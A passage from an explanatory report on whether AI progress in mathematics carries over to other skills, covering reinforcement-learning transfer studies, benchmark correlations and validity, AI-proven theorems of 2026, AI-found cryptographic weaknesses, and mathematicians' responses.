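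Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics tests. For the rewarded copy, this index was about 80 percent on other reasoning tasks, but it falls to about 15 percent without one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 percent. The starting score is also doubtful, because Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured 54.3 percent for the same original model on the same benchmark. The way Huan and colleagues ran the test may have hidden much of what the model could already do.

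Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same mathematics problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, rewards | Gemma before | Gemma, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
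| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Medical exam questions (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Refusal accuracy (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

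With rewards, Qwen improved at programming, science and planning but got worse at using tools, following instructions and handling requests it should refuse. Gemma got worse at science and planning but better at using tools. Gemma's mathematics hardly improved, though, so its results are weak evidence of how a large gain in mathematics affects other skills.

### Why training can help one task and hurt another

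Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating each answer as two steps. The model picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely. To test this, they collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training, and grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training did more than remove strategies, since 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used one that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers.

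In their mathematical version of this idea, M is the set of strategies that would work on a new problem. S is the set that training favours for it, which depends on how closely the new problem resembles the training problems inside the model. If P₀ gives the original model's probabilities, then after long training the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

P₀(S ∩ M) / P₀(S).

Suppose the original model derives an answer step by step half the time, tests candidate answers 30 percent of the time, and recalls a similar case 20 percent of the time. Training on mathematics favours the first two strategies, and in the limiting case it eliminates the third. On a new problem that only testing candidates can solve, the chance of choosing the right strategy then rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. On a problem that requires recalling a similar case, it falls from 0.2 to zero. Real training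 is less extreme, but the formula shows how one round of training could improve a model's programming while making it worse at another kind of task.

By this account, transfer should be weakest in fields where people reason least like mathematicians. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about law, finance and medicine, comparing 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained an average of 11 percentage points on mathematics and 6 on programming, but lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-heavy subjects.

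Because the published models differed in their training data, algorithms and settings, Hu and colleagues also trained their own small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 mathematics problems alone. It improved at mathematics and programming but got worse at knowledge-heavy subjects. On average, it gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points on everything else. When they started from a different small model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics but only 1.4 points on the other tasks. With longer training, the gap between mathematics and the other tasks widened and then levelled off.

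The experiments suggest that the link from mathematics to programming in Haupt and colleagues' weighting formula is positive. The link to medical and legal questions looks close to zero and may be slightly negative.

### Is mathematics special?

Improvement in programming after mathematics training does not show that the mathematics itself mattered. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training on mathematics with training on ordinary chat requests, using copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,000 prompts each. A program checked the mathematics answers, while a reward model (a second AI model trained on human preferences) scored the chat responses without seeing a correct answer.

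| Score, in percent | Before | Mathematics, checked answers | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024–2026) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training helped with programming as much as mathematics training did, and it nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500. Mathematics training had a clear advantage only on the hardest competition problems, and chat training was much better for conversation. An AI model judged the conversation test, so those scores may partly reflect preferences that it shares with the reward model. The programming scores do not have that weakness, and they fit Bubeck's point about general methods better than his point about mathematics,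 since most of the benefit came from reinforcement learning whichever prompts the researchers used.

Some of the apparent transfer also comes from how scoring programs find answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examined four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one example, both models correctly choose option B for a runner's average speed. The original model names option B in its last sentence, while the trained model puts the letter in the box that mathematicians use to mark a final answer. A scoring program that checks only boxes therefore marks the original model wrong.

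On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and school science, the trained models gained an average of 22.5 points when graded by commonly used scoring programs. When Lyu rescored the same answers with a program that accepts either answer format, the gain was 4.0 points. Across these comparisons combined, answer format accounted for 82 percent of the apparent gain. The figure was 77 percent when AI models read the answers independently of Lyu's program.

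This correction does not apply everywhere. For a pair of models with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Lyu also generated new answers and chose which scoring programs to apply, so the 82 percent figure cannot be subtracted directly from published results. Yin and colleagues checked their own mathematics results for the same problem and found that only 1.8 percent of the original model's answers on MATH500 had correct reasoning but a badly formatted final answer. The programming gains in these studies are therefore more convincing evidence of transfer than gains on multiple-choice tests.

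How a model is trained on mathematics also matters. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ways of supplying reference material during training. A version that learned to find and use the material itself improved by 1.7 points on a web research test and 2.3 points on a test of learning from supplied documents. On the web research test, versions trained with fixed material did worse than the original model.

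All of these experiments used models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. A much larger model may generalise better, and training on many subjects at once can repair damage that training on mathematics alone would cause. The losses in the tables are therefore a poor guide to how a commercial model will behave, but they show that getting better at mathematics does not automatically make a model better at other work.

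### Why benchmark scores rise together

Outsiders have to judge the leading models mostly by published scores, and these tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how 15 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put models in the same order, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields, such as mathematics and programming. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in programming.

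*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

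Scores on different benchmarks are correlated partly because newer models are better at nearly everything, and Epoch AI warns that this makes benchmarks covering many years look more closely correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured the effect on 96 versions of recent models, each with scores on twelve benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variation, and it closely followed the models' release dates. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the share fell to 59.6 percent. With so few models, the size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all.

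Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the remaining correlation between scores on different tasks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all, so the scores would look much the same as in a deep world.

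In a deep world, a gain in mathematics is good evidence of gains elsewhere, even on tasks that nobody has tested. In a contingent world, it is evidence only while developers keep working on everything else. If a company there moved its staff and computing power from health advice to mathematics, its mathematics score would rise while its health score stalled, and the old correlation between the two scores would not have predicted this.

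Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent explanation. After removing the general factor, it found a weaker pattern in which some models were good at carrying out multi-step tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. These were mostly Anthropic's Claude models, which fits the company's emphasis on programming. The weakness in mathematics did not last. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Anthropic may have worked specifically on mathematics in the meantime, or its models may have improved at mathematics because they improved generally. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how the company trained the model.

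A better test would use a task that developers have not trained for. If scores on it rise as fast as general ability, that favours the deep explanation. If they stay flat until developers begin training on similar tasks, that favours the contingent one. But as Epoch AI points out, outsiders can't be sure that a task is unfamiliar to a model because they don't know what it saw in training.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes two attempts to get around this. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained on it. Models also write large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that models have some general ability. But a computer can check both the puzzle answers and the programs, and Epoch AI says the degree of generalisation is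 less clear for tasks that are harder to verify. Advice, teaching and negotiation are all harder to verify.

A developer could test more decisively whether mathematical skill carries over by training two copies of a large model identically, except that one gets extra mathematics, and comparing them on non-mathematical tasks. This would repeat the experiment of Huan and colleagues at full scale.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

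Some newer benchmarks take their tasks from jobs. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce the kind of work that professionals are paid to do. Zhu studied twelve benchmarks, including GDPval and three others meant to stand in for paid or multi-step work, and asked whether these four measure something that ordinary tests miss.

They did not form a group of their own. After Zhu accounted for release date, the statistical rule chosen in advance found only one factor behind all twelve benchmarks. A plain average of a model's scores on the other benchmarks predicted 77 percent of the variation in its scores on the four work benchmarks, compared with 46 percent for release timing and model size alone. Summarizing the other scores with three factors instead of one average raised the 77 percent to 81 percent, but the average predicted better when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

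A model that does well on academic tests is therefore likely to do well on GDPval. Zhu's study provides only indirect evidence about mathematics, because the other eight benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents and following instructions, with no separate category for mathematics. The average used to predict each work benchmark also included the other three work benchmarks, which makes prediction easier.

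The Remote Labor Index is closer to an ordinary purchase of labour. Its designers took real projects from freelancing platforms, and people compare the AI's finished product with the one a human professional delivered. A model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent. In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for that model and about 21 percent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

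Astra's work was worse than a professional's on about four out of five freelance projects, even though it had solved nearly every problem on FrontierMath's Tier 4 two months earlier. So a model can score almost perfectly on the hardest mathematics questions with checkable answers without being a good freelancer. A freelancer has to decide more than someone answering such questions, including what the client wants and when the product is good enough to hand over, and no program checks whether those decisions are right.

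Mathematical skill and performance on paid work may still be related, since scores on the index rose more than sixteenfold in the same 13 months in which models went from solving a few Tier 4 problems to nearly all of them. Fable 5.2 is also strong in mathematics, judging by its predecessor's score of 88 percent on Tier 4. The comparison covers only three models, and Anthropic published it to promote one of them, but it shows that models with similarly high mathematics scores can differ by a factor of two on paid work. A client choosing between them would therefore learn little from their mathematics scores.

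### What the benchmarks measure

Comparisons of this kind assume that each benchmark measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) examined that assumption by reviewing 445 benchmarks for language models. According to Zhu's summary, only 53.4 percent came with any evidence that they measure what they claim to (construct validity). Only 16.0 percent reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

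*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes what such evidence would involve. A designer first narrows a broad idea, such as mathematical reasoning, to an explicit definition that specifies what to observe, then builds the test, applies it and checks whether the results are valid. Separating the definition from the test lets people without technical training argue about the definition. For example, a teacher might object that mathematical reasoning should include explaining a solution to a student, which a benchmark that checks only the final number does not test.

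Wallach and colleagues list several ways to check a test, including whether its scores agree with those of other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and differ from those of tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI found that scores on two benchmarks in the same field correlated only slightly more than scores on two in different fields (0.79 against 0.68). By these standards, a label such as "mathematics" or "coding" adds less information than it appears to.

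A test should also predict something outside itself, a property called predictive validity. Zhu's prediction study checks this only partially, because it uses benchmarks to predict other benchmarks. As Zhu acknowledges, a benchmark could predict other benchmarks well and still be a poor guide to how well a model does professional work with real tools and people.

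## Case reports: what the mathematical results of 2026 have led to

During 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and people have begun to act on some of the answers. These cases are evidence about the first route from mathematical skill to benefit, in which the theorems themselves are useful.

In September OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The computation cost at least about $15 million, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*. On 6 October the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. He found it with Anthropic's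 model Claude, and the Lean version ran to 17.4 million lines, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had regarded this since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

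Cases like these can show that something is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires counting the failures too. The October release is more informative to outsiders than most because OpenAI reported how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number at about 4,000. The model made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9 percent. It solved 63 percent of those 372 completely and special cases of another 27 percent, so it fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

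Cases also lack a control group. Nobody can observe what mathematicians would have proved in 2026 without AI, or what OpenAI's staff and computers would have done instead.

### Practical uses so far

OpenAI has suggested that the results will be useful outside mathematics. Its September announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, describes mathematics as a fundamental science in which "novel discoveries may result in a wide range of applications".

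Three days after the October release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, told readers who had asked about such applications that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. But he thought that anyone who harped on this misunderstood how advances in mathematics lead to advances in the rest of science and technology. He had no doubt that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 groups of results, they would find new uses for them, some practical.

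One of the most admired results in the release concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues called the result's significance unprecedented and rated its practicality as "none". The theorem removes chance from some algorithms, such as one that tests whether a number is prime, but the versions that use chance were already fast. Six weeks later, the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the result.

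Results about algorithms seem closer to practice because people can run algorithms. Two of the best-known problems are 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook algorithms take about n³ steps for n points. After decades of very small improvements, theorists adopted the working hypothesis that nobody could lower either exponent. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm discovered by Claude that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

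For a list of a billion numbers, n² is about 1.017 times n<sup>1.9992</sup>. A computer that carries out a billion steps per second would need nearly 32 years for the textbook algorithm and about six months less for the new one. This assumes that a step of the new algorithm takes no longer than a step of the old. If each step took 2 percent longer, the new algorithm would be slower overall.

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Steps saved at n = 1 million | Size at which the steps halve |
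|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.1% | about 10<sup>376</sup> |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% | about 10<sup>602</sup> |

The new 3SUM algorithm would halve the work only on lists too long for anyone ever to have, since the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

Theorists also care about the result because they had used reductions to show that many other problems were at least as hard as 3SUM or shortest paths. A reduction turns any fast method for problem B into a fast method for problem A. If everybody believes that A has no fast method, the reduction is evidence that B has none either. But once somebody finds a fast method for B, the reduction also gives one for A.

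Claude found a fast method for one of the B problems. In one version of the problem, a network has two large groups of points and one small group. For each chosen pair of points, one from each large group, the task is to count the points in the small group that connect to both. This amounts to computing a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. The method starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm for computing the whole product and skips operations that serve only unwanted entries. Existing reductions then gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and many related problems.

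One of those is tree edit distance, the least editing needed to turn one branching structure into another, which biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules. The exponent in its running time also fell from 3 to 2.9995, a change that would be too small for a biologist to notice. A practical gain would require a much larger speedup from similar methods.

The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, is one of the most widely used calculations in engineering. Since the 1960s, the standard algorithm had taken about n log n steps. The October release contained a method that takes about n (log n)<sup>0.9999999999999</sup> steps, which saves about three parts in ten trillion for a signal with a million points. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI proved that the true number of operations is close to n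 (log n)<sup>1/2</sup> when a computation may only add numbers and multiply them by constants. For a million points, that is smaller than n log n by a factor of about 4.5. Within seven weeks, a speed-up that Aaronson had said nobody would use soon was followed by one that would matter if its hidden overhead turns out to be small.

It could still be too slow to use, because these formulas describe how the number of steps grows and leave out a constant multiplier, which can be enormous. Multiplying two tables of numbers with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 10<sup>12</sup> multiplications by the school method. On the same day in November, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent for this task is exactly 9/4, so no one needs to look for a lower one. Ignoring the multiplier, that exponent would mean about 10<sup>9</sup> steps, a thousand times fewer. But the record-holding methods of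 earlier decades, with exponents near 2.37, have such large multipliers that no one uses them, and the exponent alone isn't enough to tell whether the new method is any better.

So far, the 2026 theorems have mostly led to more theorems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that build on the company's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. One is about sums and products of real numbers, and another is about the time needed to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta function result.

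### How long theorems take to become useful

Number theory is the standard example in favour of Aaronson's optimism. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for it. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, an encryption system based on number theory.

To receive secret messages with RSA, Alice picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She then chooses two exponents, 3 and 7, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. She publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To send her the number 4, Bob computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder on division by 33, which is 31. Alice raises 31 to the seventh power, takes the remainder on division by 33 again, and gets 4. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into its primes could also work out the 7. Real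 keys use primes with hundreds of digits, which nobody has known how to recover from their product in a reasonable time.

In 1763, Leonhard Euler published the theorem that makes Alice's seventh power undo Bob's third power. It had no practical use of this kind for 214 years, because such encryption also needed computers, networks on which strangers wanted to exchange secrets, and the idea that a key could be partly public, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

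The history of number theory shows that a theorem with no foreseeable use can end up protecting a large part of the world's commerce. It is poor evidence of how often that happens, since people tell this story because it ended well. A fair estimate would have to trace what became of all the theorems from some period, including the forgotten ones.

The example also supports the condition that Aaronson attached to his forecast. Euler's theorem was short and generations of students had learned it, so the inventors of RSA could recall it when they needed it. RSA also did not need a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because its users choose their primes with fast randomized tests. For this reason, Leech and colleagues saw no practical value in a theorem that removes the randomness.

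AI could shorten the delay in applying results by doing some of that work itself. Aaronson mentions this as the alternative to human understanding, though he would rather keep people at the centre. In cryptography, the delay in 2026 lasted months.

### Cryptography: when is it good to find a weakness?

On 25 November Aaronson predicted that some of the new algorithms would break encryption systems now in use. He was virtually certain, based on several sources, that AI companies already had at least one such result, but he declined to guess what it was.

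Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published results about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and in hundreds of dimensions it becomes very hard to find the grid point closest to a given spot. New encryption systems rely on problems of this kind because a large quantum computer could break RSA but, as far as anyone knows, not a well-designed lattice system. One of OpenAI's ten advances is a proof that even a rough answer to the closest-point problem is hard to find in the worst case. This is some reassurance about lattice systems, but hardness in the worst case is little evidence that the problem is hard for the particular lattices a system uses.

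In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they are unrelated to Anthropic's papers on lattices. The companies told the US government promptly, but they named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. They said that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for encryption that resists quantum computers. Both companies are bringing forward their switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took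 the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

The government had been less consistent. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be true if the attack takes a lot of resources or is hard to reproduce now but will become easier.

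The companies justify the research by arguing that it gives defenders time to act. Cryptographers come to trust a system when many people have tried and failed to break it, so looking for flaws is normal practice. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Whether early discovery helps depends on who would find the flaw next and how fast everyone else can change systems. Suppose a hostile group would have found the flaw on its own at the start of 2029, and a bank would have replaced its encryption at the start of 2031. Without a warning, the group could read the bank's traffic for two years. With a warning in late 2026, the bank would switch by mid-2027 and the group would learn nothing useful.

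Now suppose the details leak at the start of 2027. The bank is exposed for six months instead of two years. A hospital that cannot afford to hurry, and finishes in 2031 with or without a warning, is exposed for four years instead of two. The discovery has then helped the bank and harmed the hospital. So it matters a good deal whether the two companies keep the details secret, and whether organisations that are slow to change get help.

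An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic today and read it once a method of breaking the encryption becomes available. An earlier warning gives people more time to switch encryption, but switching protects only messages they have not yet sent. A medical record intercepted in 2025 stays at risk even if the hospital changes its encryption in 2027.

Goldwasser's point is a strong argument against halting defensive research, but weaker evidence that progress in AI mathematics has made the internet safer. The companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they are adding safeguards to stop their own models from helping to develop attacks. If other developers' models will soon be able to find the same flaws, the warning partly protects against the spread of the same mathematical ability. Its benefit is real, but has to be weighed against a danger that the technology brought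 closer. Nobody outside the two companies and the government can yet estimate either, because the necessary facts are secret. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult.

A benchmark of unsolved problems would count an attack on a widely used code and a proof that a code is secure as one solved problem each. In Haupt and colleagues' model, the two would need different welfare weights, and the weight on the attack could be negative for anyone who might lose control of it.

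### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

Aaronson expects practical benefits to come after people understand the new ideas, so it matters whether AI proofs spread understanding. Many leading mathematicians fear that these proofs hinder it. On 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Within a week it had over 7,000 signatures.

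The signatories argue that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is conceptual understanding. Until recently the proxy worked because nobody could solve a famous problem without new insights, and other mathematicians then spent years on talks, discussions and simplifications until those insights reached textbooks. Some ideas became tools for the whole population decades or centuries later. Students learned their trade by struggling with problems. An AI company that mass-produces solutions, often in a rush and without proper citations, provides answers without this process. The signatories think this could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas, and they expect other professions to face the same problem.

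This is Goodhart's law in its causal form, applied to mathematics instead of AI. A solved problem was a good sign of understanding because a human had to understand something to solve it. A system that can reach the solution another way breaks that connection, just as test-taking technique breaks the one between exam marks and knowledge. The argument is strongest if all the AI proofs are correct.

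The October release offers some support. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had spent years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the best standard methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, told him that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". To find out what one key part of the argument achieved, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra to combine claims from all over the paper. She also found the central construction completely new and thought there was a lot to learn from it. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

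With the 3SUM algorithm, an AI solution started the chain of talks and simplifications that the medallists feared it would cut. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed. When Claude found one that worked, they set out to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, derived further consequences and wrote it up. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), appeared before the end of October. But a couple of experts had been waiting for exactly this idea, and they had only one paper to digest. Few of the other 372 problems are likely to have readers so well prepared, and mathematicians have limited time to read.

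### Replies to the medallists

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but he discovered for himself how sequences of differences behave, and so understood them far better when a teacher covered them later. So he accepts that people learn from problems they don't solve.

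Gowers rejects the ranking of goals. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, others see it the other way round, and many fall in between. He thinks this variety has been good for the subject, and he does not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. His objection does not refute the medallists' worry about students and ideas. Mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems may lose the most if machines solve those problems first.

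Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees more sharply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages and is more than any one person can fully absorb. He compares the lost skill to finding longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge that earned rich rewards and now only requires a GPS receiver.

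The comparison fits some parts of mathematics better than others. A sailor wants to know the ship's position and doesn't need to know how the receiver calculates it. Similarly, someone who needs a faster algorithm can run it without understanding it. But the truth of the Riemann hypothesis gave most people nothing they could use. Many mathematicians already believed it, and number theorists had proved theorems that assumed it. They hoped a proof would explain why it was true.

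In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Oxford professor András Juhász asks what would happen if cancer researchers refused a cure that AI could find in weeks because they valued the slow process of running experiments. He argues that anyone who wants to keep AI away from certain problems faces a dilemma. If solving them has no value to the wider public, society may ask why it pays people to work on them, but if it does have value, keeping AI out works against the public good.

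Unlike a cure, which helps a patient even if no doctor understands it, a theorem helps most people only after somebody has understood and applied it. Juhász partly allows for this when he says that a "checkable, human-readable proof" makes new techniques available for study. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that AI companies had not met that condition in October. The dilemma is an argument against a ban, and the medallists did not ask for one. They asked the people who control the technology to remember what mathematical work is for.

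Aaronson calls the wish to keep problems out of AI's reach "totally untenable". He argues that anybody may try open problems, including a hated corporation, and that nobody could enforce a ban once every subscriber can use AI to work on them. He also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, above all on safety. Mathematicians have put most of their effort into rules about how companies publish, which are easier to enforce than rules about who may think about a problem.

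### Two ideas of progress

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as progress in mathematics. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes two models. In the checklist model, mathematics advances when someone proves the next item on a fairly recent list of major problems. In what she calls the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and people keep renegotiating where it should go in light of their purposes, desires and experience.

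Under the checklist model, which measures progress by the problems solved, 2026 was probably the best year in the history of mathematics. It is too early to tell under the other model, which measures progress by the new questions, definitions and fields that grow out of the results, because those take time. Every benchmark in the FrontierMath and Erdős series is a list of problems to solve, so a high score is direct evidence of progress under the checklist model but only indirect evidence under the other.

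In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, gives an example of what a checklist misses. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians picked up those concepts, and a 700-page book now develops the theory around them. Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal. He says the profession's unwritten rules award no points for definitions and give the best jobs to people who prove the hardest theorems.

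In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes the same point against the medallists. He agrees with them that mathematics is about understanding. But departments count papers, journals compete for results, and hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. He argues that it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. On this view, output was already a bad proxy for understanding, and AI has made it so easy to produce that nobody can go on using it as one.

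### Young mathematicians

People at the start of their careers have the most to lose, since they need results to get jobs. In July Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student in mathematics, published an essay about the fear that AI systems would soon make human mathematicians obsolete. Kasirzadeh reports that Hampshire described "a profound spiritual crisis". In September Aaronson wrote that he no longer had any clue what to tell his graduate students about their career prospects. Juhász, already a professor, also fears for his job. These are the fears of a few people, and they may be too gloomy. But if many young mathematicians leave because they expect the worst, mathematics will lose people who might have turned AI proofs into ideas that others can use.

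On 22 and 23 October, the Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications at Harvard brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls on universities to change their incentives as the relative merits of different kinds of scholarly work shift, and on universities and funders to put early-career mathematicians first. The participants also want machine-checked proof to supplement existing mathematical practice, with experts in each subject guiding the libraries that such proof depends on.

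Students at the California Institute of Technology tried a change of target on a small scale. In August a group of them planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open conjectures for 40 hours, and Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged $1 million in computing credits or a matching sum. An open letter warned of "destructive impacts" and drew thousands of signatures. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, then got the two sides talking. The two sides agreed that the event would look for new proofs of old results instead, especially those whose proofs are long and hard to follow. The proof of one candidate result is more than 250 pages long.

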